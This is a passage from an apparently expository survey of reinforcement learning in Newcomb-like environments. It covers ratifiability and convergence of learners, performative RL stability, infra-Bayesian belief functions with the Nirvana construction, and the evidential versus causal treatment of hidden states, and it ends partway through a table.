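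In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. If the policy chooses a with probability p, then a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both strongly ratifiable, and so is choosing a with probability 1/3, where the two actions are worth the same. That mixture has the lowest average reward of any policy, but a learner is unlikely to stay there, because a becomes the better action when p rises above 1/3 and b does when p falls below it. The learner could still settle on always choosing b, which earns half as much as always choosing a.

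In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent also copies the agent's probabilities. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock always draws, so it averages 0, the best possible result. But always playing rock isn't strongly ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to play each move with probability 1/3, which averages −3, the lowest average of any policy.

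| Problem | Best policy | Its average reward | Strongly ratifiable policies | Their average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb bandit | Always one-box | 10 | Always two-box | 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Toss a coin | 5 | Toss a coin | 5 |
| Asymmetric version | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 |
| Coordination game | Always a | 2 | Always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | 2; 1; 0.67 |
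| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Always the same move | 0 | Each move with probability 1/3 | −3 |

Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game where the opponent follows the agent's policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy. They map each policy π to the set of policies that take only the most valuable actions under π. This set is never empty, and it is convex because a mixture of such policies also takes only those actions. Action values change continuously with π, so the sets vary regularly enough for the theorem to apply. Some policy therefore belongs to its own set, which makes it strongly ratifiable.

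If the environment doesn't depend continuously on the policy, there may be no policy that takes only the actions that are best under that policy. Suppose Death always goes to the city that the traveller is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability 1/2 or more, Death goes there, and only fleeing is best. Otherwise Death goes to the other city, and only staying is best. So every policy has some chance of taking an action that isn't best under it.

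Even when a strongly ratifiable policy exists, a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't converge to any policy, because the only candidate chooses both actions with equal probability, and an ε-greedy learner always favours one action.

A softmax learner can toss a coin, so Bell and colleagues built the *Repellor Problem* to defeat it. There are three actions with probabilities $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$, and the expected reward of action i is

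$$\pi_{i+1}+4\cdot 13^3\,\pi_i\prod_{j}\left(\pi_j-\tfrac14\right),$$

where the action after the third is the first, and the second term applies only if every probability is at least 1/4. The only strongly ratifiable policy is the uniform one. But near it, an action that becomes more likely also becomes more valuable. For example, if an action's probability rises from 1/3 by 0.01 and the other two fall equally, the second term adds about 0.03 to its value. The learner then plays that action more, and moves further from uniform.

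Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero has probability zero of converging in this problem. The proof assumes that the learner explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for every action, and receives random rewards that prevent its estimates from being exactly equal.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* conjectures, but does not prove, that softmax learners that cool slowly also fail to converge in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The evidence is five simulated runs in which the probability of playing rock did not settle. In these runs, the learner estimated each move's value as the average of all past rewards for that move, and the temperature at time t was 1/log t.

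However, softmax learners often do converge. Bell and colleagues tested this on the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where a successful learner is easy to distinguish from one that is still choosing at random because its temperature is high. The temperature on the n-th turn was $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations for each α at intervals of 0.025, and 510,000 for each α at intervals of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the entry for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 turns. Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the ratifiable policy and 5 to a traveller who always goes there, so 5.5 separates the two. The learner converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough, and the curve of success rates consistently had a kink at α = 0.5. They have no theory of the rate of convergence, but remark that it seemed slow for such simple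 problems.

### How often the learner takes each action

A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action a stable fraction of the time. Bell and colleagues prove some constraints on these frequencies for bandits with a discount factor of 0. They assume that the learner explores less and less and otherwise takes an action with the highest estimated value, as an ε-greedy learner does.

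If an ε-greedy learner's action frequencies converge, all the actions it takes a positive fraction of the time must be equally good when played deterministically. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so if the learner's frequencies converge, it ends up spending nearly all its time in one city. A slowly cooled softmax learner in the same environment usually ends up going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, so the rule for choosing actions changes the outcome.

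If more than one action has a positive frequency, then for each of these actions, some other action must also be at least as good when the learner plays the first one deterministically. Otherwise the learner would never have a reason to leave it.

Another condition applies to actions that the learner keeps exploring but takes a vanishing fraction of the time. If the exploration isn't concentrated at unusual moments, any such rare action must either be no better than some frequent action while the learner is playing that frequent action, or be worse than the frequent actions once the learner plays the rare action regularly.

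In the Newcomb bandit, these conditions allow a learner to one-box almost all the time without ever settling on one-boxing. Two-boxing yields about 15 when the learner usually one-boxes, but only about 5 when it usually two-boxes. Suppose an ε-greedy learner uses average past rewards as its entries, explores 1% of the time, and has mostly one-boxed so far. One-boxing has averaged about 10. Exploratory two-boxing eventually raises the entry for two-boxing above 10. The learner then switches to two-boxing until that entry falls below 10 again. The rewards from two-boxing must therefore average about 10, so the learner two-boxes deliberately about as often as it does by exploring, or about 2% of the time in total. Its average reward is about 9.9.

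This doesn't contradict the main theorem, because the learner's policy keeps switching and so never converges. Another learner whose first action is two-boxing could get a reward of 5, find that one-boxing gives a reward of 0, and stay with two-boxing. The main theorem therefore limits which policies a learner can converge to, but doesn't guarantee that it will converge.

Bell and colleagues conjecture that in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors even the frequencies fail to converge for an ε-greedy learner. As evidence, they plot the expected changes in the frequencies, and the plot seems to have no point that attracts the learner. They also report five runs with ε = 0.01, in which the learner switched between moves in cycles that grew longer and longer.

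### Learners that score whole policies

A learner could avoid these problems by assigning values to policies instead of actions. In the Newcomb bandit, it might try one-boxing with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, for many rounds each. Its average rewards would be 5, 5.5, 6 and so on up to 10, so it would choose to always one-box.

A similar result holds when evolution selects the players. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models a population of players and a population of predictors, who predict each player's choice by observing the player's type. Players who take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utilities one-box, while those who ignore it two-box. If players are predictable, evolution favours the one-boxers.

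Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent that repeats whatever earned high rewards in similar past problems arrives at the same recommendations. What the agent learns depends on whether it credits a reward to the coin toss it used to decide or to the action that resulted. If it records that tossing a coin averaged 7.5, it will learn to one-box more often. If it credits the resulting actions, it will find that two-boxing averaged 10 and one-boxing averaged 5.

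The distinction disappears if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, because one-boxing then has the higher action value if that accuracy is high enough. In early experiments, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested SARSA and other basic learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that they settled on the actions with the highest expected utility.

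The agent's choice also depends on how the reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, models reinforcement learning as an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and the overseer sees the agent's choice but not the money. An overseer who uses evidential reasoning would score one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An overseer who uses causal reasoning would hold the contents of the box fixed and score two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. In both cases, the agent follows the overseer's decision theory. If the overseer instead sees the money, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory. Oesterheld assumes that the agent has already learned a model of the world, so the result covers what an agent would choose but not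 how it learns.

Scoring whole policies takes many trials, since even a small problem has a huge number of policies. Bell and colleagues mention a possible shortcut, training a network to predict the expected return of any policy it receives as input, but they leave open whether this is practical.

### Stability in performative reinforcement learning

Research on performative reinforcement learning studies the same gap between action values and policy values. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced the subject, building on work about predictions that change what they predict. The paper defines two goals, using M(π) for the MDP that policy π induces. A policy π is *performatively optimal* if no other policy π′ earns more in M(π′) than π earns in M(π). It is *performatively stable* if no other policy earns more than π in M(π).

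For a fixed π, M(π) is an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman optimality equation holds inside it. A policy that is strongly ratifiable on every state is therefore performatively stable, and in a bandit the two conditions are identical. Mandal and colleagues remark that the setting of Bell and colleagues has no notion of equilibrium, because the environment depends on the policy in a random way. But in an NDP the policy determines the outcome probabilities exactly and only the outcomes are random, and ratifiability is the corresponding notion of equilibrium.

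The stable policy and the optimal policy can differ even when the environment has only one state. If a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, let the reward be 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, for some small positive ε. The stable policy always takes b and gets a reward of 1/2 per step. The optimal policy takes a with probability 1/4 and gets an average of 1/2 + ε/8, because occasionally taking a raises the reward for b.

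Much of this research concerns *repeated retraining*, in which the learner repeatedly deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, and switches to the best policy for it. In the Newcomb bandit, the learner two-boxes after one round. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who starts by always staying switches to always fleeing, then back again, forever.

To prevent such oscillation, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the learner's objective that favours spreading visits over many states and actions. They prove that retraining then converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if the environment changes gradually enough with the policy and the strength of the penalty, λ, is above

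$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Here S is the number of states, and $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ limit how fast the rewards and transitions change with the policy. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both limits equal to 0.001, λ would have to be about 197,000. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it.

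Convergence in their experiments needed far less. Several agents jointly steered an actor through a grid, with a discount factor of 0.9. The learner chose the direction, and the others could override it for a small penalty. They responded to the learner's current policy through a softmax rule with a parameter β, where a higher β makes the response more abrupt. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when β was 200. With β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and it converged faster for larger values. When the learner took one step towards a better policy each round instead of finding the best one, retraining converged with small steps and diverged with large ones. When the learner estimated the environment from sampled trajectories, more samples brought it closer to the stable policy.

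*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends retraining to environments that adjust slowly, as drivers might to a new kind of car. Its algorithm combines samples from several deployments, which suits environments whose response depends heavily on their earlier behaviour.

### Stability without gradual change

Retraining can fail to converge if the environment responds abruptly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example in which a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. No single prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. But if the learner randomises equally between predicting 1/2 and predicting slightly more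 than 1/2, the outcome is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and no fixed prediction would have a noticeably lower average error on those outcomes.

Farina and Perdomo prove that prediction problems always have a solution of this kind. They use *no-regret* algorithms, whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models that such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, however the population responds.

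Mandal shows that this result does not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. In a corridor with two steps, an agent goes left or right at each step. One side is safe and the other is fatal. The safe side is the same at both steps, and the layout is whichever one is worse for the agent's policy. Suppose the agent randomises equally between two policies that are almost coin tosses, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right. It then faces each layout half the time and survives about a quarter of the time. Always going left would survive half the time in the same environments, so the mixture isn't stable. Yet the agent gains nothing by changing its choice at only one step.

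Mandal therefore distinguishes *global* stability from *local* stability. Global stability compares the mixture with any other policy, while local stability evaluates changing the action in each state, holding fixed how often the deployed policy visits that state. In a more general version of the corridor, every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount, but local stability is achievable.

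He proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly it changes. After each deployment, the algorithm raises each action's probability in proportion to an exponential of its value, weighted by how often the policy visited the state. The final policy is chosen at random from those deployed. With ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee requires about 35,000 deployments to reduce the shortfall to 1, out of a maximum return of 10. That is feasible for a website but not for a car company that sells a new model each year.

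Global stability requires the transition probabilities to stay within $\epsilon_P$ of a fixed reference, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon_P$ = 0.01, the shortfall can be 9 out of a maximum return of 10, so the result guarantees almost nothing. Mandal also proves that a learner that sees only a limited number of its own trajectories cannot avoid some shortfall proportional to $\epsilon_P$.

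None of these guarantees implies a high reward. In the Newcomb bandit, a mixture of policies that one-boxes with average probability p falls short of stability by 5p, because a two-boxer placed in the same environments would earn 5p more. An algorithm that drives this shortfall to zero must therefore end up two-boxing.

### Learning the optimal policy

To find the optimal policy, a learner has to account for how the environment responds to changes in the policy. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives how the return changes with the policy. An ordinary policy gradient algorithm measures only the effect of choosing better actions more often. The paper's gradient adds a term for how the policy changes the rewards and another for how it changes the transitions.

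In the Newcomb bandit, an ordinary policy gradient algorithm moves towards two-boxing, the more valuable action. If the algorithm includes a reward term for the opaque box being full more often as the probability of one-boxing rises, it moves towards one-boxing instead, because the gain from this term is twice the loss from giving up the transparent box.

Basu and colleagues' algorithm needs a model of how rewards and transitions depend on the policy. They prove that it gets close to the optimal policy under certain assumptions about the form of the environment, with an error of up to about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the error can be about 10, and returns range from −10 to 10. In their experiments, the algorithm earned significantly higher average returns than the algorithm of Rank and colleagues and a version of repeated retraining.

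*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that needs no model. The algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, deploys both versions, and compares their returns. After many comparisons, it moves the policy in the direction that seems best. In the Newcomb bandit, for instance, one-boxing with probability 0.51 would earn 7.55 on average, and one-boxing with probability 0.49 would earn 7.45, so the learner should one-box more.

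Chen and Huang prove that this algorithm finds a policy as close to optimal as desired if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and every policy visits every state often enough. They also add a reward for randomising, which must be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response, so "optimal" here means optimal for the modified reward. Each halving of the permitted error multiplies the number of policies to evaluate by about 16. In a short simulation, the algorithm reached higher returns than repeated retraining, with and without the added reward.

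### What a model has to preserve

The average reward of each policy does not determine which policy a learner will reach. Each policy earns the same average reward in the Newcomb bandit as on the fixed machine, which always pays 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. A Q-learner that keeps exploring will learn to one-box on the fixed machine, but in the Newcomb bandit it can settle only on two-boxing. Someone who replaced the bandit with the machine in a simulator would find the right policy to deploy, but would wrongly predict what a learner would do if it kept training after deployment.

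How to compare two models therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a designer will choose a policy and then leave it fixed, it is enough that both models assign the same value to each policy, since this preserves the ranking of policies. Of two such models, the one that rewards the highest-ranked action may be better for training, because an ordinary learner can find the optimal policy in it.

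If the learner will keep learning in the real environment, the model has to reproduce the learner's experience. With only one state, it is enough for every policy to have equal histories, meaning the same joint distribution of actions and rewards, in both environments. On each turn the learner draws an action from its current policy and receives a reward, so its tables and later policies also have the same distribution in both environments, whether or not it ever converges.

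With several states, equal histories may not be enough to preserve learning outcomes, because a learner can change its policy partway through a run. In the casino with a back room, a player who usually chooses the left lever could get in and then learn to prefer the right one. The player would then be in the back room with a policy that could never have got them there. Two casinos might treat this player differently even though every fixed policy has the same histories in both. The two environments therefore need equal responses in every state the learner could be in, including states its current policy would never reach.

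## Replacing a policy-reading environment with a set of ordinary ones

We can also model a predictor with a set of ordinary environments instead of one that reads the policy. The method comes from infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor.

Kosoy describes the problem behind the theory in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over exact hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to everything the learner might observe. The usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. That assumption fails if the world contains a predictor that simulates the learner, because the true hypothesis would be at least as complicated as the learner itself.

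An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that describes only some property of the world. If the world is a sequence of bits, for example, one hypothesis might be that every second bit is 0. The set then contains every distribution with this property, whatever it implies about the other bits. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), this rule follows from natural axioms on preferences.

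### One environment for each prediction

Take a policy-dependent environment ν, which gives the odds of the next observation from the history h, the action a and the policy. For each deterministic policy σ, build an ordinary environment $e_\sigma$ with σ hard-coded as the prediction. As long as the agent acts as σ would, $e_\sigma$ responds as ν responds to σ. If the agent ever acts differently, it goes to a special outcome with infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call *Nirvana*:

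$$e_\sigma(\,\cdot\mid h,a)=\begin{cases}\nu(\,\cdot\mid h,a,\sigma)&\text{if }a=\sigma(h),\\[2pt]\text{Nirvana}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each $e_\sigma$ is ordinary, because its odds depend only on the history and the action. The score of a policy π is its lowest expected reward over all the $e_\sigma$. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, there are two environments:

| | One-boxing hard-coded | Two-boxing hard-coded | Worst case |
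|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Two boxes | ∞ | 5 | 5 |

In the worst case, one-boxing yields the smaller of 10 and infinity, and two-boxing yields the smaller of infinity and 5, so the agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the infinite payoffs would be 0 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing. The worst cases would then be 0 and 5, so the agent would take both boxes.

Because of the infinite reward, the worst case is always one where the prediction is correct. In $e_\pi$, the policy π never departs from the prediction, so it gets exactly what it would get in ν. In any other environment where π has some chance of departing, however small, its expected reward is infinite, so the minimum never falls there. Kosoy points out to Filan that the agent's experience can't contradict this model, since the agent never sees an accurate predictor fail.

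By the same arithmetic, the construction can allow only deterministic policies. An agent that one-boxes half the time would depart from the prediction half the time in both environments, so its score would be infinite and it would prefer randomising to any deterministic policy. To model randomising, we can put a random device in the environment and let the agent choose its setting. If the setting p makes the agent one-box with probability p, and the predictor foresees the setting but not the result, then $e_p$ pays 5 + 5p on average to an agent that chooses p and sends an agent that chooses any other setting to Nirvana. The scores then match the average rewards in the Newcomb bandit. If we don't trust the device, we could also let the predictor foresee the result.

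### Why a finite bonus can fail

In the table above, a bonus of 10 would have worked as well as an infinite one. But a finite bonus can fail when a wrong prediction is unlikely to be revealed.

Suppose both boxes are transparent and the prizes are the same. The predictor fills the second box for participants who would take only that box if they saw it full, and leaves it empty for everyone else, but 1% of the time it does the opposite. Participants can also take 7 instead of playing. The best policy is to play, take only the second box if it is full, and take both if it is empty. This earns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 on average.

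In the environment where "always take both" is hard-coded, the second box is empty 99% of the time. A participant following this policy then takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets 5. In the other 1% of cases the box is full, and the participant takes one box and reaches Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 100, the average, and so the policy's score, is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The agent therefore declines a game that is worth 9.95.

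Nirvana has to be worth at least 500 for the worst case to return to the correct prediction. With an error rate of ε instead of 1%, it has to be worth at least 5/ε, so no finite bonus is large enough for every error rate. Discounting causes a similar problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus the agent can collect only after 50 steps is worth about 1/200 of its full value at the start.

### Belief functions

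A set of environments can contain differences that no policy can detect. Suppose a set has one environment that always shows 0 and another that always shows 1, and we add a third that shows 0 if the agent pulls the left lever and 1 if it pulls the right. An agent that pulls left can't tell the third environment from the first, and an agent that pulls right can't tell it from the second, so adding it doesn't change the worst case for either agent.

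Kosoy and Appel therefore work with *belief functions*. A belief function maps each policy to the set of distributions over histories that an agent following that policy might face. In the example, the belief function is the same with or without the third environment.

The agent also has to update these sets as it makes observations, which requires more than distributions. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the participant for $100. On tails, it gives the participant $10,000 if it predicted that they would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing. The Nirvana construction gives the same scores, so the agent plans to pay.

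Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores tails, paying scores −$100 and refusing scores 0, so it abandons its plan to pay. To prevent this, infra-Bayesian updating keeps two extra numbers with each distribution. One is a weight, the probability that the distribution gave to what happened. The other is an offset, the expected reward from the outcomes the observation ruled out. If paying is hard-coded, the weight is 0.5 and the offset is $5,000, so paying scores 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = $4,950. If refusing is hard-coded, the offset is 0 and refusing scores 0. Paying therefore still ranks above refusing, as it did before the toss.

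A distribution multiplied by a weight is a *measure*, whose total need not be 1. In its full form, a belief function maps each policy to a set of measures with offsets. The sets must also be consistent with one another, so that a policy specified only up to some time gives a shortened version of what the complete policy gives.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal problems

Kosoy and Appel divide belief functions into three classes by how the environment can depend on the policy. Each class in the table includes the ones above it.

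| Class | What can affect the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The agent's actions | A gambling machine with unknown odds |
| Pseudocausal | Also any prediction that the agent would have some chance of proving wrong | Counterfactual mugging |
| Acausal | Any feature of the policy | Transparent boxes with a perfect predictor |

A belief function is *causal* if it comes from placing every policy in the same set of ordinary environments, with no Nirvana. The original Newcomb's problem is causal when policies are deterministic, because the fixed machine gives the same results as the predictor. Counterfactual mugging isn't causal, because payers and refusers do the same thing when the coin lands tails, yet only payers get $10,000.

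A belief function is *pseudocausal* if it passes a weaker test. If one policy might face a distribution over histories, any other policy that would take the same actions along all of those histories must be able to face it too. Counterfactual mugging passes because a payer's distribution includes paying on heads, which a refuser would never do. For every pseudocausal problem, adding Nirvana produces a set of ordinary environments with the same worst cases.

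Transparent boxes with a perfect predictor fail the test. When the prediction is hard-coded as "always take both", the second box is always empty. Someone who would take one box only on seeing the second box full therefore takes both, scores 5 and never departs from the prediction. Someone who always takes both also scores 5, although the first policy's true value is 10 and the second's is 5. The agent has no reason to prefer the better policy, and rewarding departures can't help because the probability of departing is zero.

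The construction works if the predictor instead leaves the box empty only for agents who would take both boxes on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full. If the predictor wrongly expects an agent with this policy to take both on seeing it empty, it has to show the agent an empty box, and the agent then takes one and reaches Nirvana. The agent's worst case is therefore the full box, worth 15. An agent can make a bad outcome impossible by being ready to contradict the prediction behind it, but it can't secure a good outcome this way if a wrong prediction would keep it from ever facing the choice that would contradict it.

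Kosoy discusses several responses with Filan. One is to accept the limit as a standard of fairness, so that an environment may not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation of probability zero. A possible defense is that a learner who observes something impossible under its hypothesis should drop the hypothesis rather than keep following a plan based on it.

Another response is to give such situations an infinitesimal probability, so that Nirvana still counts there. This works, but Kosoy says it complicates the mathematics a lot. Adding noise also works. The predictor forecasts the action the agent intends, a biased coin occasionally reverses the action, and the box is full or empty according to the reversed or unreversed forecast. A wrong forecast then always has some chance of being exposed. Learning agents often need random exploration anyway, but Kosoy still finds the solution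 "a little hacky".

Even the acausal class excludes some predictors, because changes to what the policy does in the distant future must make little difference now. For example, if an agent faces Newcomb's problem forever, the predictor can look 100 rounds ahead, but it cannot fill today's box only for agents who will one-box in every future round. This condition guarantees that a best policy exists.

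### The 2026 implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner for problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. The agent's hypothesis is a set of measures with offsets, which it stores as a finite list of the set's corners. The corners are enough because the worst case always occurs at one of them and updating never creates new ones. On each turn, the agent scores a grid of policies, including randomised ones, and draws an action from the best.

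One test uses Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, where one-boxing is the best policy if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at this threshold and earned the best possible reward. The same approach found the best policies, some of them randomised, in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and the coordination game.

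These results don't test the Nirvana construction, because the program takes the policy as a direct input. The agent also starts with the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, α, so it has nothing to learn, and each policy has a single expected reward with no worst case to take. The results show that an agent that scores whole policies can find the best one when it already knows how the predictor works. The construction would give the same threshold. It would hard-code the policy that the predictor reads and represent the predictor's errors as probabilities. One-boxing would score the smaller of 10α and infinity. Two-boxing earns 1, plus 10 more whenever the predictor is wrong, so it would score the smaller of infinity and 11 − 10α. The scores are equal when α is 0.55.

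The implementation is also limited to small sets of hypotheses. Extending it to decisions over several steps is future work.

### Comparing two sets

The construction turns a comparison of two policy-dependent environments into many comparisons of ordinary ones. Every $e_\sigma$ has an environment factor, so the four-test theorem applies to it. The product-automaton search also applies if the history determines the state of $e_\sigma$. If every environment in each set has an equivalent environment in the other, then every policy has the same worst case in both sets, for any assignment of rewards to histories.

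In $e_\sigma$, everything off the path of σ is Nirvana, so the environment is determined by the histories that σ would produce in ν. Comparing the sets policy by policy therefore only checks whether two policy-dependent environments produce the same histories under every deterministic policy. The predictor that copies one run of the policy and the predictor that follows the majority of three runs both predict a deterministic policy perfectly, so they produce the same set. To distinguish them, we have to include the random device and its settings among the actions. The set also needs one environment for each deterministic policy, which is more than two million for the game of three pulls.

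Equal sets give every policy the same worst case, but different sets can do so too. In Newcomb's problem, the set of two environments gives worst cases of 10 and 5 for the two choices, and so does a set that contains only the fixed machine. The fixed machine isn't equivalent to either environment, because neither choice leads to Nirvana on it.

Kosoy and Appel use belief functions to give an exact criterion. They remove the distributions that include Nirvana, then add to each policy's set everything that could never lower a worst case. They prove that two hypotheses give the same worst case for every policy and every reward function exactly when the resulting sets are identical. This still requires a comparison for each policy, so it remains difficult when there are many policies.

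### Objections to infinite rewards and worst cases

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the theory, objects that the procedure seems equivalent to evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where the predictor is wrong. On this view, using Nirvana is only a disguised way of ignoring those worlds.

An infra-Bayesian agent and an evidential decision theorist agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about *XOR blackmail*, which *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence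 that there are no termites, so the evidential decision theorist pays. But on average, an owner whose policy is to pay loses $10,990, and one who refuses loses $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares these averages and refuses.

The objection is still right about one-shot problems where we already know the predictor is accurate. We could discard the wrong predictions and evaluate each policy with what is left. The construction is more useful to an agent that has to learn that it faces a predictor. The model of the predictor is then one hypothesis among many, and the agent can come to rely on it through repeated play.

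The infinite reward can also be derived less arbitrarily. Kosoy explains to Filan that a hypothesis can represent an impossible event as an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so a contradiction gets infinite value without an added reward.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses no infinite rewards. If the agent departs from the hard-coded policy, that branch's probability disappears. The agent minimises losses between 0 and 1, so the missing probability counts as zero loss, the best possible result. This bonus is finite, but its effect builds up over repeated episodes. Suppose each wrong prediction has a 1% chance of exposure. After 500 episodes with wrong predictions, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the probability is left. Wrong predictions can therefore add at most about 100 episodes' worth of loss, which hardly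 affects the average over 100,000 episodes.

Another objection is that Newcomb's problem gives no reason to score policies by their worst case. We could score each policy by its best case and make departures from the prediction infinitely bad. One-boxing would then be worth the larger of 10 and minus infinity, and two-boxing the larger of minus infinity and 5, so the recommendation would be the same. The argument for worst-case scores is that they give a guarantee that best-case scores don't. If the true environment satisfies the hypothesis, the agent's expected reward is at least its policy's worst-case score.

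Pessimism could also paralyse an agent, since almost any action might lead to disaster. Infra-Bayesian agents limit this with an ordinary prior over their hypotheses. They score each policy by its worst case within each hypothesis, then average those scores using the prior. A hypothesis that allows disaster whatever the agent does lowers every policy's score equally, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

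Hypotheses that allow disaster after only some actions do have an effect, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* measures how much reward an agent loses because of them. In its experiment, one arm of a bandit pays 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. Of the Bayesian agents, the table includes only the one that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the median expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

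| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian with the right prior, because it kept avoiding the better arm.

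## Modelling the agent and its world as one process

An agent that is part of its world could drop the set of policies and treat its own actions as one more thing to predict. Its model is then a *universe*, a single joint probability distribution over its actions and observations. It isn't obvious how the agent should choose an action using a model that already assigns a probability to each one.

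### What an action reveals

Everitt and colleagues model an agent inside its world by adding a hidden state s, which may influence both the agent's actions and its observations. In one example, looking at cat pictures is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether to use this evidence. For an action a, they calculate the probability of an observation o as

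$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(o\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a),\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_s P(o\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

An agent using evidential decision theory updates its beliefs about the hidden state on the action it is considering, while an agent using causal decision theory doesn't, because the action has no effect on that state.

In the *toxoplasmosis problem*, a parasite makes people sick and fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose being sick has a utility of −10 and petting the kitten has a utility of 1. Suppose also that half of all people have the parasite, and that infected people pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time. The chance of infection is then 0.8 among people who pet the kitten and 0.2 among those who don't.

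| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
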